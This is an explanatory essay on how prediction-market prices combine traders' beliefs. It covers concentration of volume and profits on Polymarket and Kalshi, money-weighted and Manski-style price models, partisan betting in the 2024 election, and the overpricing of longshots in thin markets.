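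People who leave offers waiting in the order book are called makers, and people who accept them are takers. Professional market makers post offers both to buy and to sell, perhaps at 30 and 32 cents, and earn the difference. If they think a buyer who pushed the price up knew nothing new, they soon post fresh offers near 31 cents and the price falls back. If they suspect the buyer knew something, they raise their own offers and the price stays up. A casual trader's order therefore has a lasting effect only when the professionals suspect it reflects new information.

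When a market has too few traders to fill an order book, its operator can use an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and raises it as people buy. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012) describes the logarithmic version, in which raising the price from p to r costs b × ln((1 − p) / (1 − r)). The operator chooses b, and a larger b makes the price more expensive to move. If b is $1,000, moving a forecast from 20% to 30% costs about $134.

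*Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (2015) examines when two traders with the same belief move an automated market maker's price exactly as far as one trader with their combined budget would.

### How much the largest accounts hold

A small number of accounts do most of the trading. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues analysed 1.14 billion Polymarket trades and found that 1% of wallets accounted for 79.2% of the money traded. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (2026) reports that the top 1% of makers accounted for 84.1% of maker volume and the top 1% of takers for 69.7% of taker volume. On Kalshi in 2024, the 0.2% of election traders who each made more than 5,000 trades produced 78.7% of the volume.

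Individual markets can be less lopsided than these totals. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the largest wallet supplied only about 6% of the volume on average in the busiest Polymarket markets. The Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of every wallet's share, averaged 0.013 to 0.014 in these markets. A market divided equally among 70 to 80 wallets would have the same index, but far more people than that take part in a popular market. One person may also control several of the large wallets. In 2024, one trader used several accounts to build a position reported at more than $30 million on Donald Trump's victory.

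Profits also go to few people. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, found that the top 1% of profitable Polymarket users took 76.5% of the profits. Futurism's *Getting Hosed* (2026) reports a Wall Street Journal analysis in which about 2,000 accounts, 0.1% of the total, had made almost half a billion dollars since November 2022. Kalshi told the newspaper that it had 2.9 unprofitable users for every profitable one. The losers on Kalshi are mainly takers, the traders who accept other people's offers. The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) estimates that takers lost a net $583.5 million between July 2021 and May 2026. Akey and colleagues found the same pattern on Polymarket, where successful traders mostly posted offers and unsuccessful ones accepted them.

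Marginal traders, as economists call them, are the active, profit-seeking people whose orders set the price, and there seem to be few of them. Gómez-Cram, Guo, Jensen and Kung studied 1.72 million Polymarket accounts and attributed most price discovery to about 3% of them, according to a Jerusalem Post report on their working paper. These accounts tended to react to news first and to push prices towards the eventual outcome.

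Economists disagree about how far this reflects skill. *Wisdom of a Few?* (LeCompte, 2026) reports that 44% of the accounts Gómez-Cram's team classed as skilled still qualified as skilled when the team tested them on other data. Luck alone would probably produce a much lower figure, since few accounts earned the label, but more than half lost it. Akey and colleagues found only modest persistence from month to month and think even this may come from which accounts stay in the sample.

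### The price as a money-weighted average

How traders' beliefs combine into a price depends on how much people stake when they disagree with it. In the simplest model, which Crane and Strumpf use, trader i believes that the event has probability qᵢ and buys contracts in proportion to the gap between that belief and the price p:

contracts bought = λᵢ(qᵢ − p)

The number is negative for anyone who thinks the price is too high, which means that they sell. The weight λᵢ measures how heavily the trader backs an opinion, and it depends mostly on how much money they are willing to risk. Every purchase needs a matching sale, so all these amounts must add up to zero, and that happens only when

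p = Σλᵢqᵢ / Σλᵢ

This is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by money.

Suppose ten people trade on a contract. Nine think the event has a 5% chance and the tenth thinks it has a 30% chance, so their average opinion is 7.5% and their median is 5%. If the nine together hold 10% of the money and the tenth person holds the other 90%, the price is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 30% = 27.5%, which is more than five times what nine of the ten traders think it should be.

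The nine sceptics can't correct the price because they have too little money. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, work out how much people would stake if they had "log utility", which means that doubling their money would please them as much as halving it would hurt. Someone with wealth y who thinks the event has probability q would buy y(q − p) / (p(1 − p)) contracts at price p. If the ten traders own $10,000 altogether, the optimist has $9,000 and spends $310 of it, about 3%. Each sceptic has $111, has already staked $91 of it against the event, and would not risk more at that price.

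*Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (2022) finds that in markets run by automated market makers, the price settles at a kind of weighted average of traders' beliefs, with weights that depend on each trader's wealth and attitude to risk.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz point out that a wealth-weighted average may predict better than a simple one if accurate traders grow richer over time. But this applies only to money earned by forecasting well. A trader who made the same amount elsewhere has as much influence on the price and may have no forecasting record.

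### Manski's case

Wolfers and Zitzewitz were replying to *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2006), which makes a very different assumption about risk. In its model, traders care only about their expected winnings, so anyone who disagrees with the price, however slightly, stakes their whole budget. In the basic version, budgets are unrelated to beliefs, so they can be treated as equal.

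Let the price be π, and let s be the share of traders who think the event is likelier than that. They spend a share s of all the money on contracts that pay if the event happens. At a price of π each, they get s/π contracts for every dollar in the market. The other traders spend 1 − s on contracts that pay if the event doesn't happen, which cost 1 − π each. The exchange issues the two kinds in pairs, so the numbers must match:

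s / π = (1 − s) / (1 − π)

This is true only when s = π. The price equals the share of traders whose belief exceeds it.

At a price of 20 cents, a fifth of the traders think the event is more than 20% likely, and four-fifths think it is less likely than that. The price doesn't show how far each trader's belief is from 20%. The average belief is lowest if the four-fifths are sure the event won't happen and the fifth are barely above 20%, which gives 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. It is highest if the four-fifths are just below 20% and the fifth are sure the event will happen, which gives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.36. A price of 20 cents is compatible with any average belief between 4% and 36%.

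At a price of π, traders' average belief lies between π² and 2π − π². The range is widest at a price of 50 cents, where it runs from 25% to 75%. Manski describes prices near zero or one as very informative, and in percentage points they are. In relative terms, though, a price of 2 cents fits average beliefs from 0.04% to nearly 4%, a hundredfold range, so it is a poor guide for anyone weighing a small chance of a disaster.

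If richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones, the same rule applies to dollars instead of people. For the ten traders above, the price then depends both on who has the money and on how boldly they bet:

| | Equal money | The optimist has 90% of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Median opinion | 5% | 5% |
| Average opinion | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Price if stakes are proportional to disagreement | 7.5% | 27.5% |
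| Price if everyone stakes their whole budget | 10% | 30% |

None of the ten traders thinks the probability is 10%, the price in the bottom row. The price is 10% because exactly one trader in ten thinks the probability is higher.

### How close prices come to the average belief

Wolfers and Zitzewitz call Manski's case a worst-case scenario, since few people would stake everything on a tiny disagreement. They calculated prices for several more cautious kinds of trader. When beliefs were spread evenly over ten percentage points, the price was usually within about one point of the average belief, and the gap grew as beliefs spread further. Traders bolder than those with log utility pulled the price towards 50%, and more cautious ones pushed it towards 0% or 100%. Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, also found that the result depended on both traders'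 caution and the spread of their beliefs.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz then looked for evidence in real markets. On the eve of the 2004 US election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls showed that 62% of Americans thought he was more likely to win. They tried various assumptions about risk and the spread of opinion, and the average estimate of Bush's chance of winning that fitted both facts was always between 54% and 59%.

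Their larger test used a free contest in which about 1,320 people per game gave probabilities for American football results, under a scoring rule that rewarded honest answers. Prices on a real-money exchange were close to the average of the players' probabilities. Where the two differed, the prices were further from 50%. Very cautious traders would produce this pattern, which is the opposite of what Manski predicted.

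Neither test measured the traders' own beliefs. The first assumed that they matched the American public's and the second that they matched those of the contest's players, so both assumed there was no selection gap. That may be harmless for football, where the public information is good and opinions are similar, but it is a bigger assumption for a subject on which forecasters' answers vary predictably with their community.

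In the final version of his paper, Manski accepted that the price equals the budget-weighted average belief if traders have log utility. He still concluded that the price generally depends on how traders' beliefs, budgets and attitudes to risk are related. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that prices are less reliable when they are near $0 or $1, when beliefs vary widely, or when trading is restricted.

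The first two warnings apply to an AI catastrophe, because most forecasters think it very unlikely and a few think it quite likely. Suppose a hundred equally rich traders bet on whether a catastrophe will happen, and 95 of them see a 0.4% chance while five see a 50% chance. The median in a survey of them would be 0.4%. The market price would be 2.9% if they bet in proportion to how far their estimates were from the price, and 5% if they bet everything they had.

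## Does an unrepresentative set of traders bias the price?

Most prediction-market traders are young men, but that alone doesn't make prices wrong. If the price is roughly an average of traders' beliefs weighted by money, an unrepresentative group of traders skews it only when those staking the most money have skewed beliefs. Nearly all the research on this is about elections, because analysts can estimate which candidate a trader supports and soon check who won.

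### The marginal-trader hypothesis

In 1988 members of the University of Iowa could trade contracts on that year's US presidential election, with a limit of $500 each. Forsythe, Nelson and colleagues (1992) found in *Anatomy of an Experimental Political Stock Market* that the prices forecast the result better than opinion polls did, even though the traders showed substantial bias. For example, traders tended to overestimate how many other people shared their views, an error psychologists call the false-consensus effect.

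Forsythe and colleagues argued that the price depends on marginal traders, so it can be accurate even when the average trader is biased toward a preferred candidate. Enough Iowa traders were free of this bias for the market to work well. If a candidate's supporters push the price too high, unbiased traders can profit by betting against them, which brings the price back down.

Unbiased traders can keep the price correct only if they have enough money. Suppose a candidate has a 50% chance of winning, and 200 supporters each spend $20 on the candidate's contracts regardless of price. Unbiased traders with at least $4,000 can take the other side of every bet at 50 cents, which keeps the price correct. If they have only $1,000, the price rises to 80 cents, where the supporters' $4,000 buys 5,000 contracts and the unbiased traders' $1,000 buys the 5,000 opposing contracts at 20 cents each.

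Forsythe, Rietz and Ross (1999) acknowledged that they had no direct test of the hypothesis. Some indirect support comes from *When are prediction market prices most informative?* (2018), which examined prices on Intrade, an online exchange that has since closed, around the release of opinion polls. Each release set off a burst of trading, much of it by inexperienced people, after which prices reflected the available information less well. They began to reflect it better again when experienced traders arrived over the following hours.

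### Large traders on Intrade and Polymarket

Intrade also provides evidence against the hypothesis. In *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, Rothschild and Sethi (2016) examined every trade in Intrade's market on the 2012 presidential election, which ran for two years and involved 6,300 accounts. Some traders exploited small price differences and rarely held a position for long, while others built up large bets on one candidate. Crane and Strumpf summarise the study as showing that prices leaned towards the best-funded traders rather than the best-informed ones.

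In a 2015 draft, Rothschild and Sethi describe widespread wishful thinking and a sustained, "modestly successful" attempt at manipulation by one well-funded trader. They still found the market's forecasts highly accurate. Free Systems' *Inside the Markets Aggregating Political Reality* cites the same research as evidence that other traders quickly corrected the price of Mitt Romney's contracts. The two accounts differ on how long the distortion lasted. Accurate forecasts don't rule out manipulation, because a price can be a few points too high for the weaker candidate and still show which candidate is the favourite.

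The marginal-trader hypothesis assumes that the people who move the price are also the least biased, but a rich trader may not be. The same dispute arose on a larger scale in 2024 over the Polymarket trader who had bet more than $30 million on Donald Trump. Sethi told the *Wall Street Journal* that manipulation was probably why Trump contracts were priced so high, but withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known. Other critics blamed the crowd as a whole. The forecaster Nate Silver, then a paid adviser to Polymarket, wrote that its users had become more favourable to Trump.

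During the campaign's last month, Polymarket's price gave Trump an average chance of 59.5%, 2.4 points higher than Kalshi's and one to two points higher than British bookmakers' and the betting exchange Betfair's. Crane and Strumpf do not estimate how much of the gap came from the one large trader. Even if he caused all of it, his effect was modest, unless traders in the other markets copied Polymarket's price, in which case the gap understates his influence. Trump's victory doesn't show whether the trader biased the price, because a trader can push a price too high and still back the winner.

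### Testing the hypothesis on Kalshi

Crane and Strumpf ran the first large test of whether traders' characteristics affect election prices. Kalshi gave them anonymous records of its election trading from 4 October 2024, when it first offered election contracts, to election day on 5 November. Customers bought $338 million of contracts in that time, almost two-thirds of it in the last five days.

Someone who wants Kamala Harris to win but expects Trump to win has a financial reason to buy Trump contracts. If people bet on the candidate they prefer, their bets should match their politics however often they trade. If they bet for profit, the link between their politics and their bets should be weaker among the most active traders, who have the most to gain from ignoring their preferences.

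Kalshi's records don't include political views, so Crane and Strumpf estimated each trader's politics from the 2024 vote in their home zip code. A trader from an area that voted 80–20 for Trump counted as 0.8 of a Republican and 0.2 of a Democrat. The partisan gap in the table is the share of Republicans' money that went to Republican positions minus the share of Democrats' money that went to Republican positions.

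| Number of trades | Share of traders | Share of volume | Money on Trump | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 0.1% | 27% | 6.8 points |
| 2–10 | 57% | 1.9% | 56% | 6.9 points |
| 11–100 | 24% | 4.7% | 59% | 4.5 points |
| More than 100 | 5% | 93% | 65% | −0.2 points |

People who traded once put 73% of their money on Harris and lost 56 cents for every dollar they traded. They may have bet out of political loyalty, or because Harris contracts cost only about 40 cents and casual bettors often overpay for unlikely outcomes with large payouts. The second explanation has some support, since even in areas where more than 75% voted for Trump, these users put slightly over half of their money on Democratic positions.

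The most active traders, with more than 5,000 trades each, made a profit of 1.5 cents per dollar traded. They paid prices that implied a 51.8% chance of winning each bet, and they won 50.8% of the time, so their prices were close to fair. About 42% of men and 42% of women made a profit.

The partisan gap of about seven points among casual traders understates the difference between Republicans and Democrats, because an area's vote is only a rough guide to one resident's politics. Suppose Republicans put 70% of their money on Trump and Democrats put 40%, a true gap of 30 points. If half of the traders live in areas that vote 80–20 for Trump and half in areas that vote 80–20 for Harris, estimating the gap from area votes would show only about 11 points.

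Crane and Strumpf therefore also compared areas where one party won more than 75% of the vote. Among people who traded once, those in Republican areas were 31 points more favourable to Republican positions than those in Democratic areas. The gap was 37 points among people with two to ten trades and −2.5 points among those with more than 100. That last estimate has a wide margin of error, and the data are consistent with a gap anywhere from about −15 to +10 points.

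### What the heavy traders were doing

Most of the heavy traders' volume came from people who held substantial positions on both sides of the presidential contest. Many of them were probably earning small margins on price movements, so we can't infer much from their holdings about who they thought would win. These two-sided traders showed no partisan gap. Heavy traders who mostly bet one way showed a gap that reached 20 points in strongly partisan areas, so trading a lot doesn't by itself remove politics from people's bets.

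The 93% figure also overstates how much of the money came from heavy traders, because volume rises each time someone buys a contract and sells it again. Heavy traders supplied 55% of the $169 million spent on buying the two main presidential contracts. The other 45% came from groups whose bets followed their politics to some extent. But across all traders and election markets, the money-weighted gap was only 0.6 points, so partisan betting had little effect on the overall balance.

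We learn more from this evidence about what didn't distort Kalshi's price than about where the price came from. Kalshi's price closely followed those of Polymarket, Betfair and the bookmakers. Two-sided traders could have kept it in line with the other exchanges without having any opinion on the election. Crane and Strumpf accept that their data can't show which exchange led the others. If the information came from Polymarket, nobody has recorded the age, sex or politics of the traders who mattered most.

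### Two factors that must both be present

Crane and Strumpf use a formula to show how an unrepresentative crowd can produce an unbiased price. Let v be a person's type, such as how Republican their area is, and let μ be the average type among voters. Traders who project their own type onto the electorate estimate its average as

μ + ρ(v − μ)

The number ρ measures how strongly they project. At ρ = 0 they see the electorate as it is, and at ρ = 1 they assume that it is just like them. Let Δ be the selection gap, the difference between the traders' average type, weighted by the money each commits, and the voters' average. The money-weighted estimate of the electorate is then μ + ρΔ, and the error in the price is approximately

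price error ≈ s × ρ × Δ

where s is how much the estimated chance of victory changes when the expected electorate shifts by one point.

The error is zero if ρ or Δ is zero. If traders don't project, it doesn't matter how unusual they are. If the money-weighted mix of traders matches the electorate, Republicans' and Democrats' projections cancel out.

On Kalshi, the average voting-area resident lived in a zip code that voted 49.3% Republican, while the average dollar came from one that voted 27.7% Republican, so Δ was −21.6 points. Suppose each one-point shift in the electorate's expected Republican share changes Trump's chance of winning by eight points. If ρ were 0.1, traders would expect an electorate about 2.2 points less Republican than the real one, and Trump's price would be about 17 points too low. In a close race, even slight projection can cause a large pricing error if the selection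 gap is wide.

Crane and Strumpf estimate a counterpart to ρ from the link between an area's vote and its traders' bets. It is about 0.5 among casual traders and 0.08 among heavy ones (95% range −0.03 to 0.24). The estimate measures which side people bought, not what they believed about the electorate, so it can't be used directly in the formula. The range for heavy traders is also too wide to show that their projection is zero.

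The direction of the selection gap also depends on the trait. Kalshi's money came from areas that favoured Harris, which would make Trump's price too low. But it also came almost entirely from men, who voted 55–43 for Trump, which would make his price too high. Critics in 2024 stressed the gap by sex. Yet among people with ten or fewer trades, men put a smaller share of their money on Republican positions than women did, and among more active traders there was no significant difference.

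The formula covers only errors that come from who the traders are. If all traders believe the same false report, the price will be wrong even in a representative market. Projection may also be harder to rule out on subjects where beliefs vary strongly with community, as they do for AI catastrophe.

### PredictIt and the limits on stakes

PredictIt, a US political exchange that began as a research project, let each trader invest no more than $850 in a contract. This limit kept a few rich, profit-seeking traders from outweighing everybody else, so the theory predicts that the crowd's politics would affect the price more than it would without the limit.

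Crane and Strumpf had records of 962 people who bet on the 2016 race between Trump and Hillary Clinton. Unlike the Kalshi data, these included some traders' party registration. Registered Democrats put 36% of their shares on Trump, compared with 58% for registered Republicans. Traders leaned towards their own party, but both groups also bought many contracts on the opponent. Donors to Clinton's campaign bought more Trump contracts than similar traders did, perhaps as insurance against a result they feared.

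Crane and Strumpf call this gap several times larger than Kalshi's, but they use individual party registration for PredictIt and the diluted zip-code measure for Kalshi. In strongly partisan areas, casual Kalshi traders had a larger gap than PredictIt's traders. The clearer difference is that Kalshi also had a group of heavy traders with no detectable gap. The PredictIt result is also less certain because only 239 of the 962 people had registered with a major party, and those 239 bought 22% of the shares.

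PredictIt's prices had problems unrelated to traders' politics. In April 2016, Sethi noted in *Fee Structure Distortions in Prediction Markets* that the prices for which party would win the presidency added up to 108%. A trader could bet against all three listed outcomes for $1.96 and be sure of receiving at least $2 before fees, since at most one could happen. Arbitrage, which means trading to lock in a sure profit, normally removes such errors within moments, but PredictIt's fees could wipe out the gain.

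Stershic and Gujral's *Arbitrage in Political Prediction Markets* found that PredictIt's contracts were chronically mispriced compared with those on the Iowa exchange in 2016, and discusses PredictIt's fees on profits and its investment limits as causes. Iowa's limit of $500 per trader was even lower, so low limits can't be the whole explanation. Schmitz and Rothschild's *Understanding market functionality and trading success* (2019) notes that PredictIt also blocked automated trading and allowed only one account per person. Together with the high fees, these rules made the exchange unattractive to professionals and left it to ordinary traders. Zitzewitz's *Limits to Arbitrage and Prediction Market Efficiency* (2026) uses PredictIt as a case study of how limits on arbitrage affect prices.

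After the 2020 election, PredictIt's prices still implied that Trump had a chance in states he had lost. *Evidence of Prediction Market Inefficiency From PredictIt's 2020 U.S. Presidential Election Markets* attributes this to traders who had concluded from misinformation that he had won. Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem* argues that the 2020 presidential markets were irrational and biased despite having many participants. The formula predicts a biased price in this case if the people who believed the misinformation were mostly Trump supporters and others couldn't or wouldn't bet enough against them.

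*Prediction Markets?*, a study of $2.4 billion of trading across more than 2,500 markets on the 2024 election, found contrary evidence on PredictIt. According to Good Authority's *The Perils of Election Prediction Markets*, the study found that 93% of PredictIt's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's, so the exchange with the strictest limits did best. However, the three exchanges offered different contracts, and PredictIt listed only two of the seven battleground states. Easier questions would raise an exchange's score even if its prices were no better.

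### How much does one election prove?

Crane and Strumpf also found that, over the last month of the 2024 presidential race, the four exchanges and bookmakers without PredictIt's limits were more accurate than three poll-based models. The markets had Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185, and the models scored between 0.241 and 0.252 (lower is better).

But all of these forecasts were about a single event. The markets scored better because they gave the winner a higher chance, so a Harris victory would have reversed the ranking, as the last column shows.

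| Forecaster | Average chance for Trump | Brier score | Score if Harris had won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 59.5% | 0.166 | 0.36 |
| Kalshi | 57.1% | 0.185 | 0.33 |
| PredictIt | 53% | 0.219 | 0.28 |
| Poll-based models | 50–51% | 0.241–0.252 | 0.25–0.26 |

PredictIt's middling score is weak evidence about investment limits for the same reason, since its price was just closer to 50%. Crane and Strumpf also calculated that someone who followed a poll-based model to bet against Kalshi's presidential price would have lost at least 92 cents per dollar. That result also depends on who won, because following these models mostly meant buying Harris contracts.

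Kalshi beat the poll-based models in all seven battleground states, but Trump won all seven, so these were hardly separate tests. In 19 Senate races its lead was small, scoring 0.090 against 0.094 for FiveThirtyEight and 0.108 for *The Economist* (lower is better). It did worse than FiveThirtyEight in the thinly traded House races.

The data have other limits. Kalshi, which benefits if people trust its prices, supplied the records. Crane and Strumpf had to infer traders' sex and could not do so for about a fifth of them. They also observed only the last month of the campaign, when forecasts of every kind are most accurate and traders will soon be paid. These limits don't undermine the finding that partisan betting fades as people trade more, but that finding comes from one exchange and one election.

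### Evidence from other elections

Zitzewitz (2026), *Are Prediction Markets Politically Biased?*, offers a better test of prices, using returns on election contracts from 1880 to 2025. If traders' politics inflated the price of one side's candidates, people who bought those contracts would lose money on average. According to Crane and Strumpf, Zitzewitz detected no such overpricing for candidates of either the left or the right. In recent elections, prices didn't appear to be inflated for candidates of any demographic group either.

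This evidence covers far more elections than the Kalshi study, but it has no information on individual traders, so we can't tell whether they were politically balanced or traded without regard to their politics. An average can also hide errors that cancel out. If prices favoured Republicans in one period and Democrats in another, the long-run returns could look fair even though prices were wrong in both.

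The betting markets of New York's financial district show that an unrepresentative crowd can still be accurate. Newspapers printed the names of large bettors, and Crane and Strumpf traced 80 from the 1900 election in that year's census. All were men, and their median age was 41, compared with 22 for the city's male population. Bankers and brokers made up 44% of them but 0.6% of the city's men. The newspapers probably named the most prominent bettors, so the full crowd may have been more varied. The betting favorite won every presidential election but one from 1884 to 1940, when scientific polling barely existed.

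Crane and Strumpf also cite research outside elections, which found that Kalshi's prices predicted official inflation and unemployment figures at least as accurately as a survey of professional forecasters. These figures come out every month, which gives traders frequent feedback and a quick return on their money.

By August 2026, 1% of wallets accounted for 68% of the trading on that year's congressional races, according to Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026). After the midterms, Kalshi and Polymarket both reported that the candidate their prices favoured had won 98% of races, according to R Street Institute's *Prediction Markets Show America Needs More Election Competition* (2026). That figure is less impressive than it sounds because most congressional races have an obvious winner. Checking for bias also requires the prices. A 98% success rate is what we would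 expect from accurate prices if favourites averaged 98 cents, but if they averaged 85 cents, the prices were much too low.

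## What distorts prices in thin and long-dated markets?

Heavy traders supplied most of the volume in Kalshi's 2024 presidential market, and their bets showed no clear link to the politics of where they lived. Such traders have little reason to enter a market that has little money in it or won't pay out for years, so its price can be wrong even if nobody trading there is biased.

### How a few dollars move a price

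In May 2025, six days before the US inflation figure for April came out, Kalshi's customers could trade on whether prices had risen by more than 0.3% in April. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) describes the order book at that time. The cheapest "yes" contracts cost 32 cents, and sellers offered only $33.60 worth at that price. The cheapest "no" contracts cost 72 cents, which is the same as selling "yes" at 28 cents, and $16.80 would have bought all of them. The 4-cent gap between 28 and 32 cents is the bid–ask spread.

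Kalshi displays the price of the last trade as a percentage, so one buyer and one seller, each spending a few dollars, could have moved the displayed forecast from 28% to 32% and back without any new information. A trader who thought the true chance was 30% couldn't have profited by buying at 32 cents or selling at 28. They could have posted their own offer at 30 cents, but someone else would have had to accept it.

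Many contracts attract little money. Bürgi and colleagues excluded contracts with less than $1,000 of trading, and the median contract in their data still attracted $8,982, counting both sides. *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, a study of the play-money site, excluded markets that lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders, which removed about a third of them.

Small pricing errors in thin and long-dated markets can last because correcting them pays so little. Suppose a "yes" contract costs 10 cents and a well-informed person puts the chance of the event at 6%. Each "no" contract at 90 cents has an expected gain of 4 cents, less about 0.6 cents under the fee formula that Kalshi used until early 2025. If 200 contracts are available, the person would risk $180 for an expected profit of less than $7.

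### The House races of 2024

Kalshi opened contracts on 24 US House races six days before the 2024 election. As with the larger contests, Crane and Strumpf compared the prices with FiveThirtyEight's poll-based forecasts using Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Contest | Money traded on Kalshi | Kalshi's score | FiveThirtyEight's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| President, national result | $168 million | 0.185 | 0.252 |
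| President, 56 state and district results | $48 million | 0.041 | 0.053 |
| Senate, 19 races | $10 million | 0.090 | 0.094 |
| Control of the House | $424,000 | 0.264 | 0.233 |
| House, 24 districts | $236,000 | 0.241 | 0.192 |

Kalshi's prices for the House districts were barely more accurate than answering 50% to every question, which would have scored 0.25. They beat FiveThirtyEight's forecasts in only four districts. A trader who followed FiveThirtyEight would have earned 58 cents per dollar before fees. But even with a tenth of all the money in those markets, that trader would have made only about $14,000, a poor reward for a professional firm that must first build a model of 24 local races.

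Crane and Strumpf acknowledge that the sample is too small to separate the effect of thin trading from one bad week. The district contracts were also new, so traders had little time to improve the prices. The model had no advantage over the Senate contracts, which attracted about forty times as much money. This fits the thin-trading explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Does more trading make prices more accurate?

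Evidence from other markets is mixed. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* covers Polymarket's 1,000 largest markets. In the less busy ones, the Herfindahl index of trading volume was 0.044 to 0.102, equivalent to trading split evenly among only 10 to 23 accounts. *Polymarket-v1 Database* found larger forecast errors in markets where orders came mostly from one side, which is typical of illiquid markets. One-sided trading may not cause the errors, since hard questions might produce both.

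Page and Clemen's *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* (2013) found no significant link between trading volume and systematic bias across 1,787 Intrade markets. Bürgi and colleagues divided Kalshi's contracts into five groups by volume and found that unlikely outcomes were overpriced in all five, slightly more so in the least-traded group.

These findings are compatible. A careless order in a thin market can push the price either way, and such errors tend to cancel out when researchers average over hundreds of contracts, but they still matter to someone who relies on a single price. Overpricing of unlikely outcomes is an error in one direction, so averaging doesn't cancel it, and heavy trading hasn't removed it.

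### Overpriced longshots

The favourite-longshot bias is the tendency of unlikely outcomes to cost too much and likely ones too little. Researchers often measure it by the return on contracts held until they pay out. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (September 2026) did this with 588 million Polymarket trades, and the answer depended on how it averaged them:

| What gets equal weight | Return on contracts bought below 10 cents | Return on contracts bought at 90 cents or more |
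|---|---|---|
| Every dollar spent | −19.3% | +0.8% |
| Every contract | −6.3% | +0.3% |
| Every event (a group of related contracts) | +4.1% | +0.4% |

An election with ten candidates is one event with ten contracts, most of them longshots. Longshot returns were worse in events with many contracts and in events on which people spent the most. The estimated 19.3% loss is uncertain, with a 95% range from a 47% loss to an 8% gain.

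A small error in probability can cause a large loss relative to the stake. The average longshot cost 1.17 cents and paid out about 0.94% of the time. That gap of about a quarter of a point matters to someone who multiplies a small probability by the cost of a disaster, though not to someone who only wants to know whether an event is likely. In percentage points, Polymarket's largest errors were in the middle of the price range. Contracts bought at 35 to 40 cents paid out about six points less often than their prices implied, and those bought at 60 to 65 cents paid out about seven points more often.

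Bürgi and colleagues studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025 and found that buyers of contracts priced at 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average. This average weights every recorded price equally and includes fees, so it isn't directly comparable with the Polymarket results. The bias was weaker in 2025 than in 2024.

The size of the bias also varies by subject. On Polymarket, buyers of political longshots lost 16% when each contract was weighted equally and 46% when each dollar was. Buyers of technology longshots lost 21% and 19% by the same two measures, although the 19% loss could be due to chance. Sports contracts showed no such bias.

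### Who loses, and why?

*The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* sorted Polymarket accounts into five groups by experience, and all five lost money on longshots, from 22% in the most experienced group to 44% in the second least experienced. The gap between impatient and patient traders was larger. When every contract counted equally, people who accepted a seller's price for a longshot (takers) lost 31%, while people who posted their own offer and waited (makers) lost 3.5%. On Kalshi, across contracts at all prices, takers lost 31% on average and makers lost 10%.

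Economists have long suspected that people overestimate small chances. Bürgi and colleagues modelled traders who disagree with one another and whose average belief is slightly too close to 50%. The model fitted Kalshi's data best when that average was about 9% of the way from the truth to 50%, so that a 5% chance seemed like 9%. Without this error, the model wrongly predicted that makers would profit most on cheap contracts. But Polymarket's sports markets don't show the same bias, as they should if it came from a general habit of mind.

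Some bettors may instead accept losses on longshots for the thrill. The tenth of Polymarket accounts with the strongest past taste for longshots made 27% of the next month's longshot purchases. But they lost 22%, hardly more than the 20% that other buyers lost, so the longshot bias doesn't depend on a few committed gamblers.

Whelan, in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, argues that fees alone can produce a form of the longshot bias. Fees can't be the whole explanation on Polymarket, because longshot buyers also lost money in markets that reported no fee. A shortage of cash among sellers doesn't seem to explain it either. Polymarket sometimes lets one deposit cover bets on several mutually exclusive outcomes, which reduces the cash needed to sell overpriced longshots, yet longshot buyers lost more in those markets.

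Manski's model describes another possible distortion, in which traders who stake their whole budget pull the price towards 50% even if their beliefs are accurate on average. Transaction records alone can't test this, because they don't include traders' beliefs.

### The same price can mean different probabilities

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, used 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket to measure how the relationship between prices and outcomes varies. If p is the price and P is how often contracts at that price pay out, Le fits

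ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

Prices are well calibrated when a = 0 and b = 1. When b is above 1, the true chance is further from 50% than the price is. In political markets on Kalshi one week before they closed, b was 1.83. A price of 70 cents means odds of 7 to 3, or 2.33. Raising 2.33 to the power 1.83 gives odds of 4.7, a probability of 83%. This calculation and the last column of the table both leave out a.

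| Subject on Kalshi | b in the last hour | b one to two days before | b over a month before | Chance implied by 20 cents, over a month before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.73 | 8% |
| Sport | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.74 | 8% |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.36 | 13% |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.37 | 13% |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.20 | 16% |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 21% |

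More than a month before the result, Kalshi's prices were mostly too close to 50%, and its political prices were too close to 50% at almost every stage. Polymarket's political prices were also too close to 50%, with an average calibration slope of 1.45 (a well-calibrated market would have a slope of 1). In the last hours before a weather contract closed, Kalshi's prices were too extreme.

Large trades didn't reduce the distortion. In Kalshi's political markets, b was 1.19 for trades of a single contract and 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts, although economists usually expect large orders to carry more information. The gap remained when Le accounted for related trades, but the equivalent gap on Polymarket was not reliable.

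These corrections are rough. Le estimates that about half of the variation in b between subjects, times and trade sizes is statistical noise. There is no separate estimate of b for technology, so anyone correcting a price on an AI question has to use a value from another subject.

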